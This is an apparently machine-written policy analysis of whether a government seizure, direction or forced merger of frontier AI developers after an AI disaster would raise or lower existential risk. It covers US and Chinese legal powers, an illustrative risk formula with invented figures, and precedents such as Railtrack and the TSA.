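# Government takeover or merger of frontier AI developers after an AI disaster, and its effect on existential risk

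## What a government takeover after an AI disaster would mean

In a government takeover of frontier AI developers, a state would seize, direct or merge the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. No government is known to have done this. Writers on AI policy often discuss it as a response to disaster. In this scenario, an AI system does serious harm, voters and legislators demand action, and the government decides that private firms can no longer choose on their own what to build and release. A takeover could raise or lower existential risk, the chance that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses most of its potential, because any AI system powerful enough to cause either outcome would probably come from one of these few companies.

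A trigger disaster is harm caused by AI that is large enough to force political action but far short of human extinction or the collapse of civilization. A cyberattack by AI agents that cuts power to a whole region for weeks would probably qualify, and so would an outbreak of a disease that someone designed with a model's help. Nobody has set a lower limit. According to *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman 2026), a polemic for public ownership, the developer Anthropic believes regulators should block a model's release once more than 50 deaths or serious injuries are at stake. The threshold for a takeover would presumably be much higher.

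### The developers in December 2026

Most of the companies a government might take over are American, including the two leaders, Anthropic (maker of the Claude models) and OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put both at about 174 points in late November on the capability index of the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic had just sold shares to the public, and investors valued it at about $1.2 trillion. OpenAI's last private funding round valued it at $1.25 trillion. Buying both at those prices would cost a government about $2.45 trillion.

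Google is close behind, if it is behind at all. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November (Claude Fable 5.2, three Gemini 4 models and GPT-6.2 Astra), according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Meta and SpaceX, whose AI unit makes the Grok models, had long been in the second tier, but both had narrowed the gap by August, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026). Google, Meta and SpaceX do their AI work inside much larger companies, so a state that wanted only that work would have to separate it from the rest of the company. Several other strong developers, including Moonshot AI, Z.AI and Alibaba, are Chinese, so the US government could not seize them. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, ranked Moonshot and Z.AI above Google in early September, before Gemini 4 came out.

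The number of strong developers can change within weeks. According to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), six had a model above 50 points on the firm's index in mid-July, up from two in early June. This matters because judging a takeover requires comparing it with what would have happened without it. At present, the alternative is perhaps six to ten private developers under light regulation, with some danger of a race in which they cut safety work to avoid being overtaken.

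### Forms of control, from reporting to ownership

Nationalization, strictly defined, means that the state takes ownership of a company or its assets. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 essay, places this at the far end of a continuum of state control and predicts that the United States will move along it in stages. The broad middle of the continuum is usually called soft nationalization, in which the state gains increasing control over privately owned developers through reporting duties, contracts, security rules and release decisions. Six forms of government control are worth distinguishing.

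**Reporting duties** let the government know what developers are doing. President Biden's 2023 order required developers of powerful models to hand over safety-test results and information about large computing clusters. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president give government contracts priority and direct industrial supply for national defense. President Trump's order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", came out in early June 2026 (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). It offers developers a voluntary 30-day channel for giving federal agencies access to a model before its release, and it rejects licensing.

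**A say over releases** lets the government delay a model, forbid it or limit who may use it. It can also cover model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, since anyone who copies them has the model. In 2026 the government directed a temporary restriction on access to Anthropic's Fable 5, and the Cairo Review essay notes that nobody could say afterwards which body had the authority to settle such a dispute. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a settled authority and suggested that the government should be able to block training runs or releases, according to an Axios article that also appeared as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, since large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and small firms cannot. If he is right,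 strict release rules could reduce the number of developers without any merger.

**Directed production** goes further, because the government tells a company what to make or whom to serve first. jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* reports that in February 2026 the Department of War threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic change its terms of service. Anthropic had refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Milder versions include secret development work for the armed forces and government priority in the allocation of chips and electricity.

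**A minority stake** makes the state one shareholder among others. The US government already holds many such stakes. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* cites a count by the Cato Institute, a think tank, and the largest holding is roughly a tenth of the chipmaker Intel. Earlier administrations mostly took stakes during wars or crises and with the approval of Congress, as with hundreds of banks in 2008, but the Trump administration took its stakes without a vote. In June, Trump spoke of making AI companies "a partnership in this revolution". *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this remark to similar ideas from Senator Bernie Sanders.

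**A forced merger** consolidates several developers, or their computing power, into fewer projects. The extreme case is a single project, in which only one organization in a country or alliance is allowed to train the most advanced models. Mergers and public ownership can each happen without the other. The old shareholders could hold shares in the combined firm, or a state could own three laboratories and let them compete.

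Advocates of **full ownership** have different motives. Ackerman wants it because he regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) makes nationalization depend on market rejection and does not require a disaster. The Cairo Review essay regards full ownership as an option for a crisis, partly because it would raise questions of compensation, liability and constitutional law.

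In this report, a government has taken over a developer once it can tell the developer what to build, force it to merge, or put government people in charge. Reporting duties and release rules are part of soft nationalization, but they do not count as a takeover here because they also fit the counterfactual, in which developers stay private and are regulated. A small shareholding alone does not count either.

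### Ownership without control, and control without ownership

Each of the six forms intrudes on the owners' rights more than the one before it, but doesn't always give the government more control. For example, a 5% government stake intrudes more on shareholders than a reporting rule does, but it may give officials no say over a dangerous training run.

OpenAI has reportedly discussed offering the government a stake of this kind. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) defends small public holdings but wants them to stay passive, as non-voting shares in a separate public fund with no power to direct what models produce. The public would share in the profits while managers kept making the decisions. A government can also take income without owning any shares. A January 2026 licensing rule gives the US Treasury a share of the proceeds from certain AI chip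 sales to China, and Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) points out that this is not equity in Nvidia, the seller.

A government can also have some control over a company without owning it. Under a 2025 deal, the U.S. government holds a "golden share" in the steelmaker U.S. Steel, which lets it veto some corporate decisions while private investors own the business. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* mentions proposals to do the same with AI companies, with a veto when public safety is in danger. China has built a much wider system of control without ownership. Officials there can steer private developers through model registration, procurement, party channels and the allocation of computing power. The Cairo Review essay argues that Beijing has little need to seize anything as long as these methods work.

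Existential risk depends less on who owns the company than on who holds the model's weights, who can start or stop a training run, and who may use the model and for what. These powers can also be divided. For example, a company could hold the weights while an agency has a veto and the army has first claim on the output.

A passive stake gives a government no power over a developer's models, but it could still weaken outside scrutiny, meaning checks on the developer by people it does not control, such as independent evaluators, courts, legislators, journalists and rival firms. Kalash warns that a state with money in an AI company may become less willing to investigate it or to enforce competition and liability law against it.

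Full ownership may give a government less control than it appears to. Much of what a developer can do depends on tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how of its employees. A government can quickly seize the buildings, chips and weights, but it cannot so easily make the researchers stay. The Cairo Review essay makes this point about China, where a nationalized laboratory could lose its best people and fall behind even with privileged access to state computing power. Falling behind would help safety by delaying dangerous capabilities, but the people who leave may include those who know how to control the models.

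### Three links and a formula

Whether an AI disaster would raise or lower existential risk by leading to a government takeover depends on three separate questions: how likely the disaster is to lead to a takeover, what the government would take and how, and how that form of takeover would change existential risk compared with the counterfactual.

People often confuse the likelihood of a takeover with other questions about it, and then disagree without noticing where. A disaster may lead only to hearings or ordinary regulation, and a takeover may happen without a disaster. The Cairo Review essay lists four things that could push Washington towards a takeover: a model that crosses a recognized danger threshold, a training run that officials learn of too late, military dependence on the models, and a Chinese breakthrough. Without a disaster, the government has moved slowly. Amodei published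 a first call for oversight on 12 September, and eleven weeks later the Axios article reported that there were no new laws. This is weak evidence of how the government would respond to a disaster that killed thousands of people.

One line of arithmetic connects the three links:

*expected change in risk = P(takeover given disaster) × (risk with takeover − risk without it)*

P is the probability of a takeover after the trigger disaster. R₁ is the risk of a later existential catastrophe if a takeover happens, and R₀ is the risk if it doesn't, both counted from the day after the disaster. Overall risk is the weighted average of the two, P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₀. If a takeover were impossible, overall risk would be R₀. The difference is P × (R₁ − R₀), so a takeover raises existential risk if R₁ is greater than R₀ and lowers it if R₁ is smaller. P affects only the size of the difference.

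The bracket can be split into four parts. Loss of control means AI systems pursue aims their operators did not intend and can no longer be corrected or stopped. Misuse by others covers terrorists, criminals and anyone else who uses a model to cause mass harm. Power concentration means a small group gains so much power through AI that courts, elections, rivals and the public can no longer check it. The fourth part is war between great powers. If each catastrophe is counted once, under the cause that started it, the parts add up to the total.

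The numbers below are invented and serve only to show how the sum changes when a government merges all developers into a single project.

| Route to existential catastrophe (invented figures) | Without takeover | With takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| Misuse by others | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Power concentration | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| War between great powers | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| Total | 10.0% | 12.0% |

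In this example, the takeover reduces some risks, as its supporters hope. The project takes more care because it has no domestic rivals, and tighter security protects the model weights from theft, so the first two rows fall by a combined two percentage points. But one government now controls the only advanced models in the country, and a rival state sees the project as a weapons programme, so the last two rows rise by a combined four points. The total rises by two points. If the chance of a takeover after a disaster is 10%, the expected increase in risk is 0.10 × 2.0, or 0.2 percentage points.

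Changing one entry in the table can reverse the result. If the single project cut the risk of loss of control to 1.5% instead of 4.0%, the total risk with a takeover would be 9.5%, half a percentage point lower than without one. People who think competition is the main cause of loss of control will find this estimate more plausible, while those who fear governments more will prefer the one in the table.

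A disaster would also change the risk without a takeover, because frightened companies and legislators would do something anyway. Amodei's proposals include mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help develop its successor. If Congress enacted such rules after a disaster and they cut the total risk without a takeover from 10% to 8%, the same merger would add four points instead of two. Comparing a takeover with the world before the disaster would then understate the risk it adds.

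A takeover can take several forms, so the full calculation multiplies the probability of each form by its effect on risk and adds the results. Suppose the disaster has a 10% chance of leading to a merger, which raises total risk by 2 percentage points, and a 30% chance of leading to directed production, which keeps the private companies separate and lowers total risk from 10% to 9%. The expected change is 0.10 × 2.0 − 0.30 × 1.0 = −0.1 percentage points. On these figures, which are also invented, government action lowers risk on average even though a merger, the most drastic form, raises it.

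### Why the evidence is indirect

Nobody can use past cases to measure how a takeover affects existential risk, because there are none. Even if a takeover happened next year, observers couldn't see what would have happened without it, and an existential catastrophe would leave few people or none to record the outcome. A handful of cases could also mislead, because governments would most likely seize developers when the danger was already high. Countries with takeovers might therefore do worse than countries without them even if every takeover had helped.

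Each remaining kind of evidence bears on only part of the chain. Statutes and court rulings limit what a government can do quickly, which affects the form of a takeover and, through that, its likelihood. Government responses to bank failures, nuclear accidents and terrorist attacks are evidence about both form and likelihood, though none of the industries involved closely resembled AI. Official reactions to the AI alarms of 2026 are a closer comparison, but those alarms were smaller than a trigger disaster. Polls and forecasts mainly concern likelihood.

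The effect on existential risk is the hardest of the three links to study. Strategic arguments about whether to have one project or several, and mathematical models of races, show what follows from assumptions about how developers behave. The safety records of secret state programmes show how real officials handled dangerous technology, but that technology was not AI. War games and written scenarios cover all three links at once, but their designers and players decide much of what happens.

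## What the law lets a government seize, direct or merge

In the week after an AI disaster, a US president would find it much easier to direct a frontier developer than to take ownership of it. Several statutes let the executive branch order companies to provide services, freeze transactions or stop exports without a new vote in Congress. None of them clearly allows it to take over a whole AI company, and the broadest power to requisition property lapsed in 1953.

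### Orders under the Defense Production Act

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. It never did, according to Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* (2026), so the dispute produced no court ruling on how much power the act gives the government over an AI company. The best guide is Rozenshtein's legal analysis from the week of the threat, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026), which explains that some powers in Title I, the compulsory part of the act, are much stronger than others.

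The weakest of these powers is the priority order, which puts the government ahead of other customers for a product anyone can buy. Agencies use it routinely, including for software. Title I also lets the president make a company accept a contract it does not want, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary. The government rationed aluminum and copper this way during the Korean War. It has barely used the allocation power since then, apart from redirecting medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic, so courts have had little chance to define its limits.

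According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must also find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without significant disruption and hardship in the civilian market. The act defines national defense to include protecting critical infrastructure, so an AI attack on the power grid would probably qualify.

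Title I of the Defense Production Act probably gives the government more power over computing than over anything else a developer has. A priority order large enough to fill a developer's data centers would leave no room for a training run, even though it would not forbid one. The government might also be able to use the allocation power to assign several companies' chips to one project, which would consolidate computing power while the companies stayed separate. No president has tried to use Title I in either way.

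Lawyers disagree about whether the act can compel a company to change a model. Rozenshtein distinguishes two demands the Pentagon might have made of Anthropic. One was to supply Claude without the contract terms that forbid certain uses. The government could argue that this is the same product on different terms, while Anthropic could argue that it sells no such product to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the act's broad allocation language arguably favors the government.

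The company has a better case against the other demand, which was to retrain the model. A retrained model looks like a new product, and the act does not clearly authorize orders for things a company does not make. Federal agencies have read the act more broadly, but Commerce Department regulations let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply, unless the department directs otherwise. Courts are also wary when agencies claim sweeping powers under ambiguous statutes. In a similar dispute, a magistrate judge in New York refused to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone, but the FBI was relying on a much weaker law. Anthropic could also argue that forced retraining would violate the First Amendment by making it express values it rejects.

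After a disaster, officials would probably want companies to add safeguards. An order to add them would face the same legal difficulty as an order to remove them, because a safer model that the company has not built is also a new product. Judges might look harder for a way to uphold the order, though.

The president can sign an order under the act in a day. Willfully disobeying it is a crime, and those responsible can be imprisoned for up to a year. Rozenshtein expects that a company would comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which the court can issue within days. The company might also give in before any order came. He quotes James Baker, a former military appeals judge, who observed that potential authority can be enough leverage.

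These powers can also lapse. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals of the DPA, but Congress let it expire from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. The text of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the next expiry from 30 September to 11 December 2026. President Trump signed an extensions act on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reports that he was still using the DPA on 22 October, to open up funding for oil production. In early December, Congress had not agreed on the spending totals for its next budget bills, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*. During a lapse,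 agencies cannot issue new priority-rated contracts, although the law firm Haynes Boone thinks they can arguably place new orders under some existing contracts. A disaster during a lapse would leave the president without his quickest way to compel companies until Congress voted to renew the DPA.

A House bill would renew the act for five years but limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A committee approved it 41–0 in April, but it had no Senate companion by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service. The limit would hardly restrain a president after an AI disaster, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves. A related proposal, which the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June, might matter more. It would stop the president from controlling the civilian distribution of any material for more than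 a year, with a possible 180-day extension. A takeover that relied on such controls would need a new law within about eighteen months.

### Export controls and emergency economic powers

The government can also keep a developer from moving abroad to avoid federal control. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, examines what such a move would require. The company would need to bring its chips, money, model weights and staff, and the executive branch could block the first three without asking Congress.

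AI chips already fall under the Export Administration Regulations, which treat moving a controlled item out of the country as an export even if nobody sells it. New restrictions can take effect immediately, as they did in August 2022 when a Commerce Department letter stopped Nvidia from shipping its best AI chips to China. A frontier developer moving abroad would have to take millions of chips, far more than the few thousand that smugglers usually move at a time. Export rules can also cover model weights, as a Biden-era rule did for the largest closed models before the Trump administration rescinded it.

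The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the president freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, if he declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Redwood Research believes this would cripple a company that tried to leave the country, because the move would almost certainly involve foreign banks, landlords or investors.

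The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is a poor basis for taking over a domestic company. The threat has to come from abroad, so an accident with an American model on American servers would be hard to bring under the act unless foreign hackers had stolen the weights or a foreign state was involved. The act lets the government freeze assets, but freezing them does not transfer ownership. It allows confiscation only in narrow circumstances, such as an armed attack on the United States, and only of property belonging to foreigners who took part.

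The Supreme Court has also become less willing to read IEEPA broadly. In early 2026 it struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs, which he had based on the act. Redwood Research considers that ruling a weak precedent for AI because tariffs are taxes, while an asset freeze is a restriction. That seems right for a freeze, but a president who used the act to run a company would invite the objection that defeated the tariffs.

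These powers may affect existential risk mainly through bargaining. A developer that cannot move abroad has less reason to resist softer controls, and the government has less need to seize it. But these powers do nothing to stop a dangerous training run inside the country.

### Secrecy and mergers

Under the executive order that governs classification, US officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, or had it produced. A company's own model weights qualify only if the company works under a government contract or hands them over. Nuclear weapons data is an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made it secret no matter who produced it. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government suppress a patent application for renewable one-year periods, but a developer that keeps its methods as trade secrets files no such application. To keep a developer's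 work secret, the government would therefore have to rely mainly on contracts or ask Congress for a new law.

Antitrust law is an obstacle to a merger, but one the government can remove. The Clayton Act forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition, and a merger of OpenAI and Anthropic would be an obvious target for a challenge. Federal enforcers could decide not to challenge it, but state attorneys general and rival companies could still sue. Only Congress could securely protect the merged company from such suits.

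The DPA lets companies cooperate without merging. They can join voluntary agreements sponsored by the government, which give them a defense against antitrust claims. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists this provision among the few that never expire. Setting up an agreement is slow. In 2020 the government declared a national emergency over the coronavirus in March, but its voluntary agreement on medical supplies didn't take effect until August. In June 2026 Latta, a Republican congressman, proposed a more direct route for AI. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* would create an antitrust exemption for companies that share information about AI security risks or coordinate strategies to reduce them, including through delay. Such an exemption could weaken a race between developers without reducing their number. Neither it nor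 a DPA agreement can make unwilling companies merge.

| Power | Model weights | Computing power | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA orders | Use of the model as a service; handing over the weights is doubtful | Broad reach over chips and cloud capacity | No power to make anyone work |
| IEEPA | Can freeze transfers with a foreign interest | Can freeze transfers with a foreign interest | Cannot stop resignations |
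| Export controls | Can keep listed weights in the country | Can keep chips in the country | Can bar foreign employees from controlled technology |
| Classification | Only weights made for the government or under its control | None | Can bind people who accept clearances |
| Antitrust exemption | Companies may share if they wish | Companies may pool if they wish | Companies may cooperate if they wish |

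### Seizure without Congress

The leading case on presidential seizure is *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. He relied on his constitutional powers as president and commander in chief and cited no statute authorizing the seizure. A district judge ruled against him within three weeks. On 2 June, 55 days after the seizure, the Supreme Court upheld his ruling by six votes to three, and Truman returned the mills.

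Title II of the original DPA contained a power to requisition property, but the government's lawyers told the Court that it was too cumbersome and slow for the crisis. The ruling therefore makes it hard to argue that an emergency frees a president from the procedures Congress has set. Under Justice Jackson's concurrence, which later courts have treated as the standard test, presidential power is strongest when Congress has authorized an action and weakest when the action conflicts with the will of Congress.

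Taxpayers for Common Sense recounts that Congress dropped Title II in 1953, and Redwood Research concludes that a president now needs Congress's consent to seize a developer. But section 18 of the Military Selective Service Act gives the president a narrower power to order goods that Congress has authorized for the armed forces and to take possession of a plant whose owner refuses to supply them. A court would have to decide whether an AI model counts as an "article" or "material" under that law, though a data center could plausibly count as a "facility".

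The speed of the courts matters more for AI than it did for steel. Truman could return the steel mills intact, but officials who held an AI laboratory for the same 55 days could copy its model weights within hours, and no court order could make them forget what they had learned. A president who expected to lose in court might therefore still get most of what he wanted by seizing the laboratory.

### Paying the owners and keeping the staff

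Even when a statute authorizes a seizure, the Fifth Amendment's takings clause requires the government to pay "just compensation," usually market value, for private property it takes for public use. The Pentagon's entire 2027 budget request for Defense Production Act programs, about $30.4 billion, would cover roughly 1.2% of the $2.45 trillion needed to compensate the owners of Anthropic and OpenAI.

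A disaster would probably reduce the compensation the government owed. If investors' expectations of lawsuits and strict rules cut the two companies' value by 60%, compensation would fall to about $980 billion. Courts generally ignore losses caused by the government's own plan to take the property, so the owners and the government would spend years arguing about which losses came from the disaster. The government would not have to wait for a ruling before taking the companies, because the Constitution does not require payment in advance.

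The government would owe less compensation if it took less than a whole company. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the takings clause, and the same reasoning probably covers model weights. But if officials took a copy, kept it secure and left the company free to sell its services, the company's loss might be small. The government could owe nothing for ordering a company to stop work. During the Second World War it ordered most gold mines to close so that miners and equipment could go elsewhere, and in 1958 the Court ruled that it owed the owners no compensation. Under that precedent, a temporary ban on dangerous training runs would cost the government much less than nationalization, and it might do more to reduce the risk of loss of control.

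Compensating shareholders for a seized company would not keep its researchers. The government could not force them to stay, because the Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude, and the Defense Production Act's scheme for bringing industry executives into government relies on volunteers. A president could offer high salaries or appeal to patriotism. Export controls could also discourage researchers from leaving for foreign employers, since they would restrict what researchers could take with them. A classified project would have difficulty employing the many AI researchers who are foreign nationals, because security clearances generally go only to citizens.

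Redwood Research doubts that departing employees would know enough to compete with the companies that remain in the United States. If that doubt is correct, resignations would weaken the seized laboratory more than they would strengthen its rivals.

### Bills that mention nationalization

Congress could remove many of these obstacles, and at least two proposals raise the possibility of nationalization. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a Department of Energy testing program for advanced models and forbid developers to deploy these models without taking part. The department would also have to prepare options for overseeing artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), which could include nationalization. The plan would go to Congress and would not itself authorize a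 seizure.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with superintelligence. A Cairo Review essay interprets the phrase as an early sign of contingency planning, not as an immediate policy. The bill had not become law by the end of November 2026, so a president could not cite it in court as legal authority. It does show that nationalization is respectable enough to appear in legislative text, which might save time after a disaster.

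### Would Washington stop at partial control?

Advocates of the soft nationalization thesis predict that the US government will keep combining partial controls as its security worries grow, and will take ownership only as a last resort. The many partial controls available include seats on company boards, checks on customers, limits on computing power and security rules for staff. Officials mostly want assured access for the armed forces, protection against theft and a veto over dangerous uses, and they can get all of this without buying shares in the companies.

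The thesis also relies on the drawbacks of government ownership. American politicians generally favor private competition and believe it helps keep the country ahead in AI. Seizing the AI work of Google or Meta would also disrupt the rest of the company, and the owners would have the money and motive to fight in court for years. The Cairo Review essay expects a similar sequence, starting with reporting, then conditions on particular training runs and releases, then secret work and government priority over hardware.

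A disaster would make this prediction less certain. If an AI system killed thousands of people and Congress passed an emergency law three weeks later, the law could revive the old requisition power, which would answer the objection in *Youngstown*. It could also appropriate money and exempt a merger from antitrust law. Political objections would weaken too, because legislators who normally defend private enterprise would face frightened voters. Critics of the thesis argue that a government convinced that AI threatened its survival would find a way around the legal and economic difficulties.

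A sudden disaster could raise alarm in a few weeks as much as it would otherwise rise over several years, and if a model kept causing harm while officials tried milder measures, the continuing harm would quickly discredit those measures. Defenders can argue that politicians rarely go from ordinary regulation to total nationalization within a couple of months and would try other controls in the meantime, but this assumes that alarm rises gradually.

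Congress could not remove every obstacle to nationalization. An emergency statute cannot abolish the duty to pay compensation, make researchers stay, or quickly separate an AI division from the rest of its company. Even a president with full authority to nationalize would have good reasons to install federal supervisors and halt selected training runs while leaving ownership unchanged. The thesis is therefore strongest as a forecast about ownership. It offers much less reassurance about control, because letting federal supervisors decide what a developer may build amounts to a takeover and is legally easier than taking ownership.

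### China's existing levers

Beijing starts with more control and fewer legal obstacles. Chinese officials control model registration, and they can also open a cybersecurity review, tighten data rules or issue administrative guidance that companies have strong reason to follow. The state has also taken 1% "golden shares", which can come with a board seat, in units of some large technology firms, including a ByteDance subsidiary in 2021. The constitution allows expropriation with compensation, but courts answer to the Communist Party, so they are very unlikely to block a seizure as the US Supreme Court did in *Youngstown*.

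State control over computing power is also growing. According to The Cairo Review essay, the authorities are pressing large state-owned enterprises to build more computing capacity, and the current five-year plan provides for government purchases of computing services, model evaluation and a national system to monitor and dispatch capacity. A state that supplies a developer's computing power can slow a training run or favor one project over another without taking shares in the developer.

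After a disaster, these levers would achieve most of what a takeover would. Officials could withdraw a model from the market, put party representatives closer to its developer's managers and direct the developer to work with a state laboratory. The essay predicts that Beijing would try such steps before any formal expropriation, partly because seizure could damage the private incentives its AI industry depends on. A 2025 law reaffirmed the place of private firms in the economy, and official plans promise them talent and computing power.

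The essay lists several conditions that might push Beijing further, including a major safety or political incident, a war over Taiwan, or an indispensable company that resists guidance. Another is evidence that American developers have crossed a dangerous capability threshold while China still depends on private firms whose incentives differ from the state's. Even then, according to the essay, Beijing would probably turn to formal nationalization only if the softer instruments failed, or if a company became both central to the state's plans and impossible to manage.

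## Takeovers and mergers after earlier disasters

Governments seldom take over an industry after a disaster, even when the law would let them. But Britain took over its railway tracks, the United States took over airport screening, and Japan took over the electricity company that owned the Fukushima reactors. In 2008, American and British officials pushed failing banks into mergers. American nuclear plants stayed with their owners after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 and still became much safer.

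| Case | Trigger | Time to government or industry action | Form of control | Returned to private hands? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railtrack, Britain | Hatfield derailment, October 2000 | 355 days to administration, two years to a new owner | Non-profit company backed by the state, officially public since 2014 | No |
| Airport screening, United States | Attacks of September 11, 2001 | 69 days to a law, 14 months to federal staffing | Federal agency | Only at some airports, under federal rules |
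| Tokyo Electric Power Company, Japan | Fukushima accident, March 2011 | Almost 17 months | State fund with a majority of votes | Not by 2025 |
| Banks, United States and Britain | Failure of Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | Days for mergers, 18 days to the US rescue law | Arranged mergers and temporary state shareholdings | Most shares sold between 2009 and 2025; most mergers lasted |
| Nuclear plants, United States | Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Nine months to an industry safety body | Private ownership under tighter regulation | Owners never lost control |

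### Railtrack and the broken rails

On 17 October 2000 an express train derailed near Hatfield, north of London, when a cracked rail shattered under it. The crash killed four people and injured more than 70. Hazell, in *Rail management improvements and the reduction in broken rails since 2000*, writes that engineers had already identified the rail as defective but had put off replacing it and done nothing to reduce the danger in the meantime. The track belonged to Railtrack, which the government had sold to private investors in 1996. According to Hansard (2000), the record of parliamentary proceedings, the rail regulator had warned Railtrack that its many broken rails in the two previous financial years looked like a breach of its license.

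Ministers did not seize Railtrack after the crash. The company slowed trains across the network and replaced large amounts of track, and the share of trains arriving on time fell from an average of 88% before Hatfield to 77% afterwards, according to the National Audit Office's *Network Rail* (2004). Its costs rose, partly because an unrelated project had gone far over budget. The government brought forward £1.5 billion of funding, but Railtrack wanted more. According to Hansard (2001), the transport secretary told Parliament that Railtrack had asked him to cover all its costs, add a profit and suspend regulation for four years. He asked the High Court to put the company into administration, a form of insolvency in which court-appointed managers run the business. The court agreed on 7 October 2001.

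Network Rail, a new company, bought Railtrack in October 2002. Instead of shareholders, it had 114 members representing interest groups, and it paid no dividends. The government at first classified it as private, although a public body backed its debts.

The tracks became much safer, but the improvement started before the takeover. Figures in Hansard (2002) show that broken rails fell under Railtrack, from 952 in 1998–99 to 918 the following year and 697 in 2000–01. Network Rail's *2007 annual return* (2007) gives 192 for 2006–07, and Hazell gives 68 for 2021–22. He credits better ultrasonic testing, more grinding of rail surfaces and closer monitoring of damaged wheels. Railtrack had begun some of this work after Hatfield, so part of the later improvement would probably have happened under private ownership too.

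Network Rail had far more money to spend. Kemp, in *Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield Rail Crash*, says its more intensive track work required a 200% increase in subsidy and heavy investment in machinery. So it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the change of ownership and how much from the money.

Fatal accidents continued. In May 2002, while the administrators were running the network, a train derailed on faulty points (the movable rails that switch trains between tracks) at Potters Bar, killing seven people. In February 2007 another train derailed on faulty points at Grayrigg, in north-west England. RAIB's *Rail Accident Report* (2007), an interim report by Britain's rail accident investigators, records one death and 30 serious injuries. According to SHP Online's *Design flaw and inspection failure caused Grayrigg derailment*, Network Rail had missed an inspection there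 and did not fully understand the design of the part that failed. After Grayrigg, no passenger died in a derailment or collision on the main network until August 2020.

People still disagree about whether private ownership had been the problem. Kemp blames the way the government privatized the railway, which split responsibility for wheels and rails among so many companies that nobody was accountable for overall safety. *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain* (Evans, 2007) found fewer accidents of every type after privatization than expected. Collisions and derailments killed more people than expected, but Evans attributes this to one severe crash in 1999. Both could be right, since a railway can become safer overall while one danger grows. A government that takes over an industry after a single terrible accident may be reacting to a danger that ownership did little to cause.

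### Airport screening after September 11

The September 11 hijackers passed through checkpoints staffed by private contractors working for the airlines. The contractors paid badly, and annual staff turnover at many large airports exceeded 100%. On 19 November 2001, President Bush signed a law that created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and gave it a year to replace the contractors with federal employees. *Aviation Security*, 2004 testimony from Congress's audit office (GAO), reports that only five commercial airports kept private screeners, as part of a pilot program.

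Poor screening was only part of the problem. The 9/11 Commission later found that federal rules had allowed passengers to carry knives with blades shorter than four inches, so even a perfect screener could have let some weapons through. The government also changed those rules and made airlines strengthen cockpit doors. No terrorist has hijacked an American airliner since, but nobody can say how much the new workforce contributed to that.

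Federal screeners have done badly in undercover tests. In 2015 they failed 67 of 70 tests in which Department of Homeland Security testers tried to carry fake weapons and explosives through checkpoints, according to ABC News' *Undercover DHS Tests Find Widespread Security Failures*. Fortune (2017) reports a failure rate of about 80% two years later. The department's inspector general found that detection in checked baggage was no better than in 2009, although the TSA had since spent $540 million on equipment and $11 million on training (DHS OIG, 2019).

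Those results do not prove that federal screeners are worse than the contractors they replaced. The testers knew the system's weaknesses and set out to exploit them, and earlier tests of the contractors used different methods. Roth (2015), then the department's inspector general, found that screeners often failed to follow protocol, which could happen under any employer.

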